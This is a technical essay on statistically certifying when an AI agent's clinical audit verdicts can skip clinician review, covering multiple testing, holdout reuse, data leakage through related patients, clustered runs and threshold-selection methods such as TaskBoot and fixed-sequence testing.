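Some teams draw a new sample after each failed check and then continue the review. Lewis and colleagues find the same bias in this practice. Courts have sanctioned parties to lawsuits for missing their stated targets.

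Their solution sets the stopping point before the review begins. With a goal of 80%, a confidence level of 95% and a sample of 30 relevant documents, the team must find 28 of the 30 before it stops, instead of 24 (80%). With a sample of 158, it must find 135. The team can check the sample as often as it likes, because the required number no longer depends on what it sees. A hospital that keeps adding qualification cases until the bound reaches the target makes the same mistake as the lawyers and also needs a stopping rule that accounts for repeated checks.

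### One claim or 496

Chatrath and colleagues describe the claims for their 496 policies as *pointwise*. Each bound holds with 95% confidence for one policy and one target fixed in advance. A *simultaneous* claim would give 95% confidence that all the bounds are correct. If all 496 policies had been just below their targets, about 25 would pass by luck on average.

The 496 policies amount to fewer than 496 separate tests. Neighbouring targets often select the same threshold, and a policy that sends every case to a clinician isn't really a test. The sixteen systems stated 294 distinct confidence values on the qualification half, counting each system's values separately, so the policies can accept cases in at most 294 different ways. The policies also share the same 375 patients.

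A hospital that has already chosen a system and a target can use the corresponding pointwise result as it stands. A hospital that compares the results to find the best trade-off can't, because it is choosing on the qualification outcomes. For example, Claude Sonnet 5's policy for a target of 0.76 needs 29.6% review, but its policy for 0.71 needs only 12.0% and still has a bound of 0.783. A hospital that needs 0.76 could adopt the policy selected for 0.71 and cut clinicians' review work by more than half.

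Whether the evidence supports this depends on how many policies the hospital considered. To allow for the search, it can divide the 5% by the number of candidates and recalculate the bound. If it considered only the three targets that Chatrath and colleagues report in detail, the bound is about 0.772 and the cheaper policy still passes. If it considered every threshold that Sonnet 5's 26 stated confidence values allow, the bound is about 0.756 and the policy fails. Another reason for caution is that Sonnet 5 got ten more cases right on the qualification half than on the development half, which may be partly luck.

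The same correction applies to choosing a system. If the hospital wants to pick freely from all sixteen at a target of 0.76, each bound needs an error rate of 0.05/16, or about 0.3%. On the published counts, this lowers the bound for GPT-5.6-Luna to about 0.743 and the bound for MiniMax-M3 to about 0.755, both below the target. Thirteen systems still qualify, although Gemini-3.1-Pro qualifies only by reviewing everything.

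### Planned reuse of one qualification set

New qualification cases are expensive, so statisticians have developed methods for reusing a set. Each method limits either the number of tests or the information each test reveals.

The simplest is the correction just described, in which the hospital divides α among the tests it plans. The sum of the separate error rates limits the chance of any false pass, whether or not the tests are independent. If the hospital observes every outcome on 375 cases and its target is 0.76, the price rises with the number of planned tests as follows:

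| Tests planned | Error rate per test | Correct cases needed out of 375 | Chance that a policy with true reliability 0.81 passes a given test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 | 76% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 302 | 62% |
| 5 | 1% | 305 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 307 | 36% |

Six more correct cases are enough to cover five tests instead of one, but a good policy becomes considerably more likely to fail.

This division is valid for policies chosen in advance. If the hospital designs each policy after seeing the previous result, it must count every policy it might have tested. When it learns only whether each policy passed or failed, there is one possible first policy, two possible second policies, four possible third policies, and so on, for a total of 2^T − 1 over T rounds. Five rounds give 31 possible policies, and fifteen give 32,767.

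A hospital that stops at its first pass needs to count only k tests for k attempts, provided it learns nothing beyond "fail" each time. It tests again only if every earlier attempt failed, so the development data and its own habits have already determined what it will try next. If staff see the estimate or the individual mistakes, many more test histories are possible, and dividing α by k is no longer enough to account for them.

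Medical software developers usually keep updating a product after approval, so they have to account for the whole tree. Feng and colleagues lose less power by recycling the error rate. When a change passes, the share of α assigned to that test moves on to later tests. They also make use of the similarity between successive versions of a model. One of their methods asks the developer to write down an exact plan for future updates, and gives more power to tests of updates that stay close to the plan. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 rounds of mostly useful updates, plain division of α over the tree approved two updates on average. Recycling alone approved 4.5, and the method with the written plan approved 5.5. The methods ranked the same way when predicting dangerously low blood pressure from the intensive-care records of 500 admissions, but the differences were smaller.

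A *reusable holdout* returns scores, not just a pass or fail. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes an algorithm for this called Thresholdout, which sits between the analyst and the held-out cases. When the analyst asks for a policy's score, Thresholdout compares the policy's development and held-out scores, adding some random noise to the comparison. If the two are close, it returns the development score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns a noisy version of the held-out score and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops returning scores once the budget runs out.

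The noise keeps any single case from influencing the answers much, and smaller sets need more of it. Dwork and colleagues measure this influence with a privacy parameter, 2B/(σn), for a budget of B answers, a noise rate σ and n held-out cases. To keep the parameter at 0.05 with a budget of five, a hospital with 375 cases needs a noise rate of about 0.53, but a difference of a few hundredths decides whether a policy qualifies. With 375,000 cases, the noise rate would be about 0.0005. The method can also withstand a limited number of bad ideas, and according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), that limit grows only with the square of the number of held-out cases.

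*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses machine-learning competitions in which entrants submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Its algorithm shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, so entrants get no feedback from small lucky gains. The algorithm resisted deliberate attacks and remained useful on real submissions from Kaggle, a competition website. The guarantee again requires a large test set. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 analysis of the method, shows that keeping the error within ε requires on the order of M/ε³ cases when one entrant uses M accounts, leaving out constants and logarithms. With a single account, this formula gives about 37,000 cases for an error of three points, and an error of about 14 points for 375 cases.

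A hospital with a set of a few hundred cases is therefore limited to a few planned tests that reveal only pass or fail.

### Why large benchmarks survive heavy reuse

Researchers have tested thousands of models on the same public benchmarks without any of these precautions, and the damage seems modest. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the original procedures. Published models scored lower on the new images, but they stayed in nearly the same order, and newer models kept their advantage. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images rather than to years of reuse. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, comparing scores on the public test set, which entrants could consult repeatedly, with scores on a private set that counted only at the end.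 They found little evidence of overfitting.

Feng and colleagues mention two explanations from other researchers. Models resemble one another, so their errors on a test set overlap, and developers are not usually trying to exploit the test. Both apply to oversight policies, where neighbouring thresholds produce mostly the same decisions, so the worst cases above are less likely in practice.

The main reason to doubt that a hospital can rely on this is the size of the test set. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images. If 50 models were each 75% accurate and their errors were independent, the best score would overstate accuracy by about 0.4 points on 50,000 images and 5.0 points on 375 cases. An error of 0.4 points hardly matters in a ranking, but 5.0 points is more than READY's allowance for chance, which is about three points. Competition entrants also see only a score, whereas hospital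 staff may read the failed records and rewrite the agent's instructions to suit those records.

Leaderboards for language models show that selective reporting can do harm even when the underlying data set is large. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Selective reporting has the same statistical effect on oversight policies. On 375 audit cases, the best of 27 equally good and independent candidates would look about 4.5 points better than it is.

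### Custody and records

A hospital can make leakage less likely by keeping the answers away from the people who choose the policy. One workable arrangement is as follows:

1. Someone outside the development team splits the cases and keeps the qualification records and their reference verdicts.
2. The team chooses and freezes the policy on the development cases, and gives the custodian the complete policy together with a hash of its files.
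3. The custodian runs the policy once on the qualification cases, tells the team whether it passed, and stores the detailed results.
4. A log records every opening of the qualification files, with the name, date and purpose.

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file gives a different code. If the team deposits the hash before the test, an auditor can later confirm that the tested policy is the one the team froze. The hash can't show whether anyone had already seen the outcomes, so the custodian and the access log are also necessary.

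READY includes several of these measures. Its version identifiers tie each result to an exact configuration, and a correction creates a new record instead of overwriting the old one. When an organisation contributes a new workflow, an independent reviewer checks that the split between development and held-out cases is fixed and that policy selection has not used the held-out cases.

The reviewer relies on evidence that the contributor supplies, though, and Chatrath and colleagues do not describe an access log. Development and qualification records have the same format and differ only in a field that names the partition, so one wrong filter in an analysis script can mix them. Sealed storage for the qualification outcomes would prevent this.

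An auditor can use a recorded random seed to reproduce the split, but not to tell whether the team tried other seeds first. GLM-5.2 got 16 fewer cases right on one half than on the other, so a team that could try several splits could probably find one on which its preferred system passes. The custodian can rule this out by taking the seed from a source nobody controls, such as the result of a public lottery on a date announced in advance.

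The EU AI Act also requires some separation. Article 3 distinguishes validation data from testing data. Developers use validation data to evaluate a trained system and tune its "non-learnable parameters" (European Commission, *Article 3*). They use testing data for an independent evaluation that confirms the expected performance before the system goes on the market or into service (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 10*). An oversight threshold is a non-learnable parameter, so a hospital applying these terms would class its development set as validation data and its qualification set as testing data. The definition does not specify how many times a developer may use the same testing data.

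Medical-device regulators have a similar principle. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) lists ten principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), one of which the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran summarises as a requirement that training and test sets be strictly independent of each other. The ten are nearly identical to those that US, British and Canadian regulators issued in 2021, according to RAPS's *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (2025). A hospital that buys a finished model trains nothing, so it could satisfy the wording of that summary and still choose its threshold on the test cases. It needs to read "training" as including every choice that determines the policy.

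### Requalification after a change

A policy that has passed will not stay unchanged for long. Providers update models, hospitals revise their instructions, and the mix of patients changes. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish changes by how much of the saved evidence remains usable:

| What changes | What READY prescribes | When the hospital needs new qualification cases |
|---|---|---|
| Target, assumed review success or costs | Recompute the policy and its results from the saved records | If the qualification results prompted the change |
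| Success criterion or grading | Re-score the saved runs, or rerun cases whose logs lack the necessary information | If the qualification results prompted the change |
| Agent, tools, environment or patient population | Rerun the agent and repeat the whole procedure | If the old results influenced the new version, or the old cases no longer represent the patients |

The last column goes beyond READY's maintenance rules, which are hard to reconcile with its ban on retuning. If a hospital raises its target from 0.76 to 0.80, the maintenance rules let it select a new threshold and test it on the saved qualification records. But the ban requires new cases for any policy change made after someone has seen the outcomes.

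The two rules are compatible if the reason for the change comes from outside the test. Suppose a regulator imposes the target of 0.80 and the hospital applies the same frozen selection procedure to the same development cases. The new threshold does not depend on the qualification half, so the test keeps its 5% error rate. The hospital should still count this test as an additional one when it calculates the overall chance of a false pass. If the hospital instead raised the target because it had read that GLM-5.2 fails at 0.76 and passes at 0.80, it needs new cases.

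When a provider releases a new model, the hospital can use the old qualification set again as one of its planned tests if the provider never saw the hospital's cases and the hospital keeps its instructions and selection procedure. If staff have rewritten the instructions after reading the records that the old model got wrong, the old cases have become development data.

When a hospital measures a changed policy on new cases, a difference in the score may come from the policy, the cases or both. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration separate these effects for medical devices that keep adapting (*Learning, Potential, and Retention*, 2026). They measure how much the new version improves on current data, how much the score shifts because the data changed, and how well the new version preserves what the old one could do. In their simulations, models improved steadily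 and retained their earlier abilities when the patient population changed gradually, but a rapid change forced a trade-off between improvement and retention.

A hospital can apply the idea by also scoring the old policy on the new cases. Suppose the old policy scored 0.85 on the old set and 0.79 on the new set, and the new policy scores 0.82 on the new set. The new cases are about six points harder, and the new policy is about three points better than the old one, although comparing 0.82 with 0.85 would suggest a decline. The hospital should make this comparison for information only, after the new policy has passed or failed its test. If it uses the comparison to choose between the two policies, it has selected on the new qualification cases and must account for that choice.

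## Leakage through related cases

Information may pass between the development and qualification sets through related cases, even if a custodian seals the qualification records and runs the test only once. Suppose a patient with kidney disease has two admissions, and the random split puts one in each set. No case appears twice, but the agent reads much of the same history both times. An entry that misled it in one admission will probably mislead it in the other.

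When related cases fall on both sides of the split, the qualification set is not independent of the development data, and some of the luck that got the policy selected carries over into its test. When related cases fall together in the qualification set, they partly repeat one another, so the set holds less evidence than its size suggests and the lower bound comes out too high. Putting all of a patient's cases on one side fixes the first problem but not the second.

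### How cases come to be related

| What the cases share | Example in an audit | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Two admissions of one person | Put all of that person's cases on one side |
| Document | Two questions that both depend on one radiology report | Group cases by admission before splitting |
| Near-identical text | A discharge summary that a doctor copied into the next one | Search for long shared passages and group the cases that contain them |
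| Question template | Thirty patients audited with the same question | Keep each question on one side if the policy will face new questions |
| Task | Three attempts by the agent at one case | Keep the attempts together and count them as one case |

Groups can also form through chains. If case A shares text with B, and B shares a patient with C, all three belong on the same side of the split.

The effect of having a patient in both the development and qualification data depends on what the hospital tuned. A prompt can come close to memorising a patient, which a single threshold can't do. If staff read a failed development record and add an instruction about creatinine values taken during dialysis, the agent will probably get that patient's other admission right too. The instruction may well help other dialysis patients, but testing on the second admission overstates how much.

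An agent with a memory can carry information from development cases into qualification. Notes it stored during development are part of the policy, and the hospital can freeze them. But if the agent keeps writing notes during the test, an early qualification case can affect all the later ones, and by the 300th case the hospital is no longer testing the agent it froze. The hospital should restore the frozen memory before each case.

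An agent that looks up similar past cases also needs a filter, because the case most similar to a patient's second admission is often that patient's first, which includes the right answer. Some patients do return in practice, so the hospital may want to include returning patients in the test, in the proportion it expects to see.

Training raises the same problem. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, trained small models to judge whether other agents had completed their tasks. In one experiment, a judge labelled new cases for its own further training. A pilot version used the same calibration tasks both to decide which of the judge's labels to trust and to certify the retrained judge. The researchers then used a separate half of the tasks for each purpose. The share of work the retrained judge could safely automate stayed at 58.5%,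 so the overlap caused no visible harm in this case.

A hospital can't inspect the data a provider used to train its model. In the published CliniCARE-Bench tests, Chatrath and colleagues switched off web search so that agents could not look up answers, and showed them each question without the full grading criteria. They plan to release the patient-linked cases only to credentialed users, but the question specifications will be openly available. The training data for models developed after the release may include the grading criteria, so a hospital that tests such a model on the same 750 cases can't assume they are new to it.

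The benchmark also has its own "development subset", 148 of the 750 cases, on which Chatrath and colleagues compared agent software and settings. READY's random split should have put about 74 of these in its qualification half, so a hospital that picked its settings from the published comparisons would have tuned on about a fifth of its qualification cases.

### Counting independent cases

The *sampling unit* is what is drawn independently from the population, such as a patient or a task. It may contain several cases or runs, which together form a *cluster*. Let m be the number of runs in each cluster and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, the two outcomes are no more alike than those of runs from different clusters, and if ρ is 1, they are always the same.

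The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. In a cluster of m runs, each with variance σ², there are m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the cluster's average:

σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

If the runs were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the number of independent runs that would carry the same information.

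Gan and colleagues' test set of terminal sessions, in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands, is an extreme example. It has 520 runs on 13 tasks, or 40 runs per task, with ρ = 0.43. The formula gives 1 + 39 × 0.43 ≈ 17.8. Gan and colleagues report 17.6, and the small difference probably comes from rounding. The 520 runs are therefore equivalent to about 520 / 17.6 ≈ 30 independent runs, or a little over two per task.

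More runs of the same tasks would hardly help. Five runs of each of the 13 tasks would be equivalent to about 24 independent runs, and further runs could not raise that above 13/0.43, or about 30. Doubling the tasks to 26, with five runs each, would take 130 runs and be equivalent to about 48 independent runs.

The same holds when an agent repeats an audit. Chatrath and colleagues ran several systems three times on each of the 148 subset cases. Opus 4.8 was right on all three attempts in 64.2% of cases and wrong on all three in 17.6%. Together with its average accuracy of 72.7%, these figures imply a ρ of about 0.7, so its 444 runs give about as much information as 186 independent ones. In 15.5% of cases it gave the same wrong verdict every time, so repeating the audit would not have exposed the error.

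Ignoring the design effect makes a test too lenient. A policy just below the target should pass a test at the 5% significance level one time in twenty. If the analyst ignores a design effect of 2, the policy passes about 12% of the time. The pass rate rises to about 23% for a design effect of 5 and about 35% for a design effect of 17.6.

The correlation also determines how much luck crosses the split. Suppose each task has m runs in the development set and m in the qualification set. The sampling errors of the two scores then have a correlation of

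mρ / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If someone split the terminal sessions at random by run, with about 20 runs of each task on each side, 94% of a policy's scoring error on the development runs would be expected to carry over to the qualification runs. A policy that scored three points too high in development would be expected to score nearly three points too high in qualification, so the inflated score would appear correct.

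### A certificate that ignored the clusters

Gan and colleagues studied a decision much like the hospital's. An AI judge reads the record of an agent's attempt at a task and scores how likely it is to have succeeded. The system automatically rejects attempts with low scores, and people check the rest. The researchers want to automate as much as possible while keeping 95% confidence that the share of rejected attempts that had actually succeeded is within a set limit, called the error budget. This budget covers only the automatic decisions, whereas READY's target covers all cases.

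They split seven collections of runs by task, so that no task had runs on both sides, and read each test set once per configuration. The test sets differ greatly in how much evidence they hold:

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use dialogues | 1,280 | 84 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 257 |
| Terminal sessions | 520 | 13 | 0.43 | 17.6 | 30 |
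| Live websites, labelled by experts | 200 | 68 | 0.49 | 2.2 | 91 |
| Simple web tasks, weak agents | 512 | 32 | 0.80 | 13.0 | 39 |
| Simple web tasks, frontier agents | 256 | 32 | 0.81 | 6.7 | 38 |
| Code repair | 899 | 382 | 0.64 | 2.0 | 459 |
| Code repair, several languages | 21 | 7 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 21 |

The standard method treats the runs as independent. It calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error at each of 40 thresholds, corrected for testing 40 of them, and picks the threshold that automates the most decisions while keeping the bound within the error budget. On the simple web tasks with weak agents and an error budget of 20%, it certified automatic rejection of 98% of runs. Gan and colleagues then resampled the tasks 3,000 times and recalculated the error at that threshold. The error exceeded 20% in 17.5% of the resamples, while the method is meant to limit this to 5%.

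The main reason is that the agents succeeded in only 16% of the runs, so rejecting nearly everything gives an error of roughly 14% even if the judge contributes almost nothing. With about 500 independent runs, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and the budget would be more than three standard errors away. With 39, the standard error is nearly 6 points, and the budget is only about one standard error away. An estimate that far below its limit should exceed it about one time in six, which is close to what the researchers found.

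Gan and colleagues write in their main text that this collection has eight runs per task, but 512 runs on 32 tasks is 16 per task. According to their appendix, two agents each made eight attempts per task. The published design effect of 13 also fits 16 runs (1 + 15 × 0.80 = 13), while eight runs would give 6.6.

The evidence against the standard method is narrower than the headline figure suggests. With a 10% budget on the same collection, the error exceeded the budget in 6.9% of resamples, and on the other collections it did so in at most 3.2%. The method also performed well in simulations, where the true error is known. Even in three simulations that Gan and colleagues designed to make it fail, it exceeded the budget in at most 0.3% of trials.

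They attribute this to the correction for 40 thresholds, which makes the test at each one very strict. A hospital that tests one frozen threshold at the ordinary 5% level doesn't have that protection, so clustering would affect its result more directly.

### Resampling tasks instead of runs

Gan and colleagues' replacement, TaskBoot, is a *bootstrap*, a method that estimates how much a figure varies by recalculating it on samples drawn from the data. TaskBoot samples whole tasks, so correlated runs stay together.

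1. Fix 40 candidate thresholds at evenly spaced ranks of the judge's scores.
2. For each threshold, count the rejected runs of every task and how many of them were really successes.
3. Draw as many tasks as the data contain, with replacement, and divide the total successes among the rejected runs by the total rejected. Repeat this many times.
4. Certify the threshold if the error stays within the budget in all but 0.05/40, or 0.125%, of the draws.
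5. Use the certified threshold that automates the most.

The researchers simulated between 20 and 500 tasks with ρ of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, chose a threshold on each simulated sample, and measured its true error on 150,000 fresh runs. The true error of TaskBoot's thresholds exceeded the budget in at most 1% of 300 trials in every setting. For the real collections, the researchers set thresholds on calibration tasks and measured the error on separate test tasks. With a budget of 10%, they reported errors between 0.8% and 3.7%. These errors are reassuringly far below the budget, but a handful of collections is too few to tell whether the method fails 5% of the time or 10%.

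The resampling audit that the standard method failed is less useful for comparing it with TaskBoot. TaskBoot certifies a threshold only if resampled tasks rarely exceed the budget, so it would pass such an audit on its own data almost by definition.

TaskBoot also sometimes certifies more automation than the standard method, which ignores clustering. With one of the judges that Gan and colleagues trained, TaskBoot certified 58.5% on the live websites and the standard method certified 43.0%. In their results with 20 tasks, TaskBoot certified 3 to 9 points more, although they write that the two methods match to within a point in simulation.

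No bootstrap can produce errors that aren't in the data, which may explain part of this. If no rejected run was a success, every resample has an error of zero, however few tasks there are. On the smallest code collection, TaskBoot certified 62% of runs from seven tasks, while the standard method certified none. Gan and colleagues set that result aside because their simulations start at 20 tasks.

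This matters less for a hospital with a target of 0.76, because READY's accepted verdicts contain many errors to resample, but it would matter a great deal for a target of 0.99.

At a 10% budget, the three alternatives that don't depend on a bootstrap certified nothing on any of the seven collections, because an exact bound at a 0.125% error rate needs at least 64 rejected runs with no errors.

- **Keeping one run per task** leaves at most 84 runs for the tool-use dialogues, and only about a third of them score low enough for automatic rejection.
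- **Dividing the runs by the design effect** leaves 91 for the live websites, of which about half would count.
- **Hoeffding's bound**, which assumes only that each task's error rate lies between 0 and 1, needs at least 335 tasks even if no task has any errors.

Gan and colleagues call these methods useless at such sizes. The problem may instead be that a few dozen tasks provide too little evidence for a guarantee that doesn't rely on an approximation. With 500 simulated tasks, keeping one run per task certified nearly as much as TaskBoot did.

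### What READY's random split supports

In READY, Chatrath and colleagues require the sampling unit to match the unit the claim should generalise to. Repeated runs of a case must stay together, and the bound must account for clusters such as patients, customers or sites. For the audit, however, they split the data by case and calculated the bound as if the cases were independent.

Shared patients are probably a minor source of leakage. Chatrath and colleagues drew 30 patients for each question, and nothing in their procedure prevents one patient from appearing under two questions. Random draws from all 364,627 patients in the database would produce, on average, fewer than one pair of cases with the same patient. The real number may be higher because several questions concern overlapping groups, such as patients with sepsis, but even a pool of 10,000 patients would give only about 27 pairs.

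By design, the development and qualification sets each contain about 15 cases of each of the 25 questions, so the policy is tested only on questions that also appear in the development set. This is acceptable if the hospital wants to run these 25 questions, in equal proportions, on new patients. The ordinary bound is then, if anything, slightly cautious, because a sample with a nearly fixed number of cases per question varies less than a fully random one.

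The result says much less about a 26th question. Accuracy differs widely between questions, from an average of 91.7% over the sixteen systems for whether end-of-life care matched the patient's goals to 37.1% for a pneumonia severity score. If the hospital treats the question as the sampling unit, it can estimate ρ from the published accuracies and widen each bound accordingly:

| System | ρ within a question | Design effect | Equivalent cases out of 375 | Published bound | Rough bound for new questions |
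|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.04 | 1.6 | 230 | 0.777 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.08 | 2.1 | 182 | 0.826 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.12 | 2.6 | 142 | 0.764 | 0.74 |

These figures assume that the accepted verdicts are as correlated as the full set of verdicts. GPT-5.6-Luna's policy no longer meets the target of 0.76, and MiniMax-M3's barely does. Even these bounds are optimistic, because the threshold was chosen on the same questions. By the formula above, the correlation between the two halves' sampling errors is between 0.4 and 0.7 for these systems.

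To test the policy properly on new questions, the hospital would have to assign all of a question's cases to either the development set or the qualification set. With 13 questions and 30 patients each in the qualification set, Claude Sonnet 5's 390 cases would provide about as much information as 120 independent ones. Clinicians chose the 25 questions to cover many specialties rather than drawing them at random from all the audits a hospital might run, so a bound for new questions would still depend on future questions resembling these.

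A hospital that plans to run a single question has only about 15 qualification cases for it. All 15 would have to end correctly to show a reliability of 0.76 with 95% confidence, because with 14 correct the lower bound is 0.72.

### Splitting by time or site

A random split draws development and qualification patients from the same hospital and period, but a policy always runs on later patients. The hospital can imitate this by developing the policy on older records and qualifying it on more recent ones. Patients with admissions in both periods still link the two sets, so the hospital should assign each of them to one set or leave them out.

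Both the patients and the standard of care can change over time. The records behind CliniCARE-Bench date from 2008 to 2019, and one of the grading criteria on which AI graders disagreed most concerned a heart-failure therapy whose proper use depends on when the patient was treated. Splitting the data by time would test whether an agent copes with such a change, but only if the change fell between the two periods.

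Splitting by site works the same way for an organisation that will use one policy in many hospitals. It develops the policy at some hospitals and qualifies it at others, and the hospital becomes the sampling unit. Thousands of cases from two qualification hospitals are then only two clusters, too few to estimate how much hospitals differ. All of CliniCARE-Bench's records come from one academic medical centre, so no split of them can show how a policy would do elsewhere. A hospital that will use the policy only on its own wards needs its own cases but not a split by site.

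However the cases are split, the claim covers only the population they came from. In Gan and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6-Sol could safely reject 70.4% of runs on the live websites but none of the tool-use dialogues at the same 10% budget. The small judge certified 29.3% of the dialogues after training on other dialogues, but only 4.5% after training on everything except dialogues.

The sixteen systems in CliniCARE-Bench average about 88% on the five easiest questions and 56% on the five hardest, so a system's score depends on the mix of questions. If only the mix of cases changes, a hospital that knows a policy's reliability on each kind of case can sometimes correct for the change by weighting those figures by its own mix. The weighted estimate is less certain than the original if it relies heavily on a kind with few sampled cases, and it can't cover a kind that was never sampled.

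After adopting the policy, the hospital can look for such changes by having clinicians check a random sample of the accepted verdicts. With fifty checks a month, it could detect a fall in their accuracy from 84% to 65% fairly quickly, but it would need many months to distinguish a fall of three points from chance.

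## Choosing and certifying on the same cases

A hospital with only a few hundred labelled cases loses a lot by setting half of them aside, and it doesn't always have to. Statisticians have shown that it can choose a threshold and certify the policy on the same cases, provided the guarantee accounts for every threshold it could have chosen. The rule of two separate sets is therefore stricter than necessary for some searches, but not all.

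### Certifying many thresholds at once

If a hospital computes an ordinary lower bound at each of 40 thresholds and then picks one threshold, it tends to pick one whose bound is too high by luck. It can guard against this by making the 5% error rate apply to all 40 thresholds together. Then no bad threshold passes in at least 95% of samples, so the hospital can pick any threshold that passes.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn this idea into a general method. Applied to the audit, it has four steps:

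1. The hospital lists its candidate thresholds before it sees which verdicts are right.
2. For each threshold, it calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the policy's true reliability only just missed Y.
3. It applies a rule that has at most a 5% chance of passing any threshold whose true reliability is below Y.
4. Among the thresholds that pass, it picks the one with the least review. If none passes, it has no certified policy.

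Using the outcomes a second time in the fourth step does no harm, even though it resembles the mistake that the qualification set exists to prevent. The hospital can end up with a bad threshold only if one passed in step 3, which happens in at most 5% of samples.

The simplest rule for step 3 is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the thresholds, as the hospital earlier divided it among planned tests. With K candidates, a threshold passes only if its p-value is at most 0.05/K. Neighbouring thresholds tend to pass or fail together, so the real chance of a false pass is usually well below 5%, and the correction is stricter than the hospital needs.

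*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes an earlier method that needs fewer tests. It lets an image classifier decline to answer when unsure, and aims to keep the error rate among the answers it gives below a limit. The method sorts the cases by confidence and tests the threshold in the middle. If the upper bound on the error rate is below the limit, it moves to a lower threshold, and otherwise to a higher one, halving the range each time. With 375 cases this takes at most nine tests, so each test is allowed a 0.05/9 chance of error, or about 0.6%.

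On CIFAR-10, they chose thresholds on about 5,000 images at 99.9% confidence and checked them on another 5,000. With a 1% error limit, the classifier answered 78.6% of the second set and got 0.92% of those wrong. The error rate stayed within all six limits they tried. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the procedure to a model that identifies molecules from mass spectra.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof has a gap, however. It divides the error rate by nine as if the nine thresholds were fixed, but the search picks each one after seeing the previous result and could end up at any of the 375. The gap doesn't matter if the error rate among accepted cases rises as the threshold falls. In that case, when a good threshold fails by bad luck, the search moves up, where every threshold is good. The search can therefore reach its first false pass only if every good threshold tested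 before it passed and every bad one failed. Only one route fits that description, and it has at most nine tests. If the error rate didn't rise steadily, the hospital would have to correct for all 375 thresholds.

### Starting from the safest threshold

The hospital can avoid the correction if it tests the thresholds in the right order. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) showed this for models that return a list of possible answers, such as the diagnoses an MRI scan might support. A longer list misses the true diagnosis less often. The method starts with the longest list and shortens it while an ordinary upper bound on the risk stays below the limit.

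At some point along the search path, the true risk reaches the limit. The search can return a list that is too short only if it passes this point, which requires the bound there to be too low. That happens in at most 5% of samples. Because the point depends only on the population, not on the sample, the guarantee relies on just one test.

Bates and colleagues' proof requires that the risk never falls as the list gets shorter. *Learn then Test* drops this condition and uses a procedure called fixed-sequence testing. The hospital puts its thresholds in order, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Any order gives a valid test, but a poor one may end the testing early at a threshold that had little chance of passing.

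The natural order for an oversight policy starts from reviewing everything and lowers the threshold step by step. The earlier example of 400 development cases shows how this works, with review success assumed to be 0.90 and a target of 0.76:

| Threshold τ | Correct among accepted | Review burden | Lower bound at 95% | Lower bound at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88 of 100 | 75% | 0.878 | 0.871 |
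| 90% | 170 of 200 | 50% | 0.851 | 0.841 |
| 85% | 230 of 280 | 30% | 0.816 | 0.803 |
| 75% | 266 of 340 | 15% | 0.766 | 0.752 |
| 60% | 296 of 400 | 0% | 0.701 | 0.685 |

Fixed-sequence testing uses the 95% column. The first four thresholds pass and the fifth fails, so the hospital adopts τ = 75% with 15% review. The Bonferroni correction for five thresholds uses the 99% column, where 75% fails, so the hospital adopts 85% and doubles its review. When the hospital used these cases only for development, the margin of 0.05 also led it to choose 85%, and it still needed a second set of cases to test that threshold.

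In fixed-sequence testing, a hospital must stop at the first failure, because each bad threshold it tests after that gets its own chance to pass, and no later test will catch the mistake. A hospital that is only choosing a policy on development cases may check every threshold, because a later test will catch a bad choice. If a hospital wants to be able to continue after a failure in fixed-sequence testing, it can start at several points in the order and divide the 5% among them.

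The order also has to begin with a test that can be passed. This is difficult when the target applies only to accepted verdicts, because the strictest thresholds accept few cases, and for a 95% target even 58 accepted verdicts without an error are too few. A search that starts there stops at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoided this in an image-classification example by leaving out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. A target for deployment reliability, like READY's, doesn't have this problem, because nearly all cases go to clinicians at the start and the bound begins close to the 0.90 assumed for clinicians. The early passes therefore rest on that assumption and hardly at all on data.

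### A guarantee for most samples or on average

Conformal risk control is a related method with a weaker guarantee. It limits the error rate averaged over all the samples the hospital might have drawn, whereas the methods above limit the chance that the hospital's own policy exceeds the error limit. Suppose a procedure produces a policy with a true reliability of 0.80 in half of all samples and 0.72 in the other half. It meets a target of 0.76 on average, but half of the hospitals that use it get a policy four points below the target. READY's standard would allow a policy below the target in only 5% of samples. Bates and colleagues also chose the stronger kind of guarantee.

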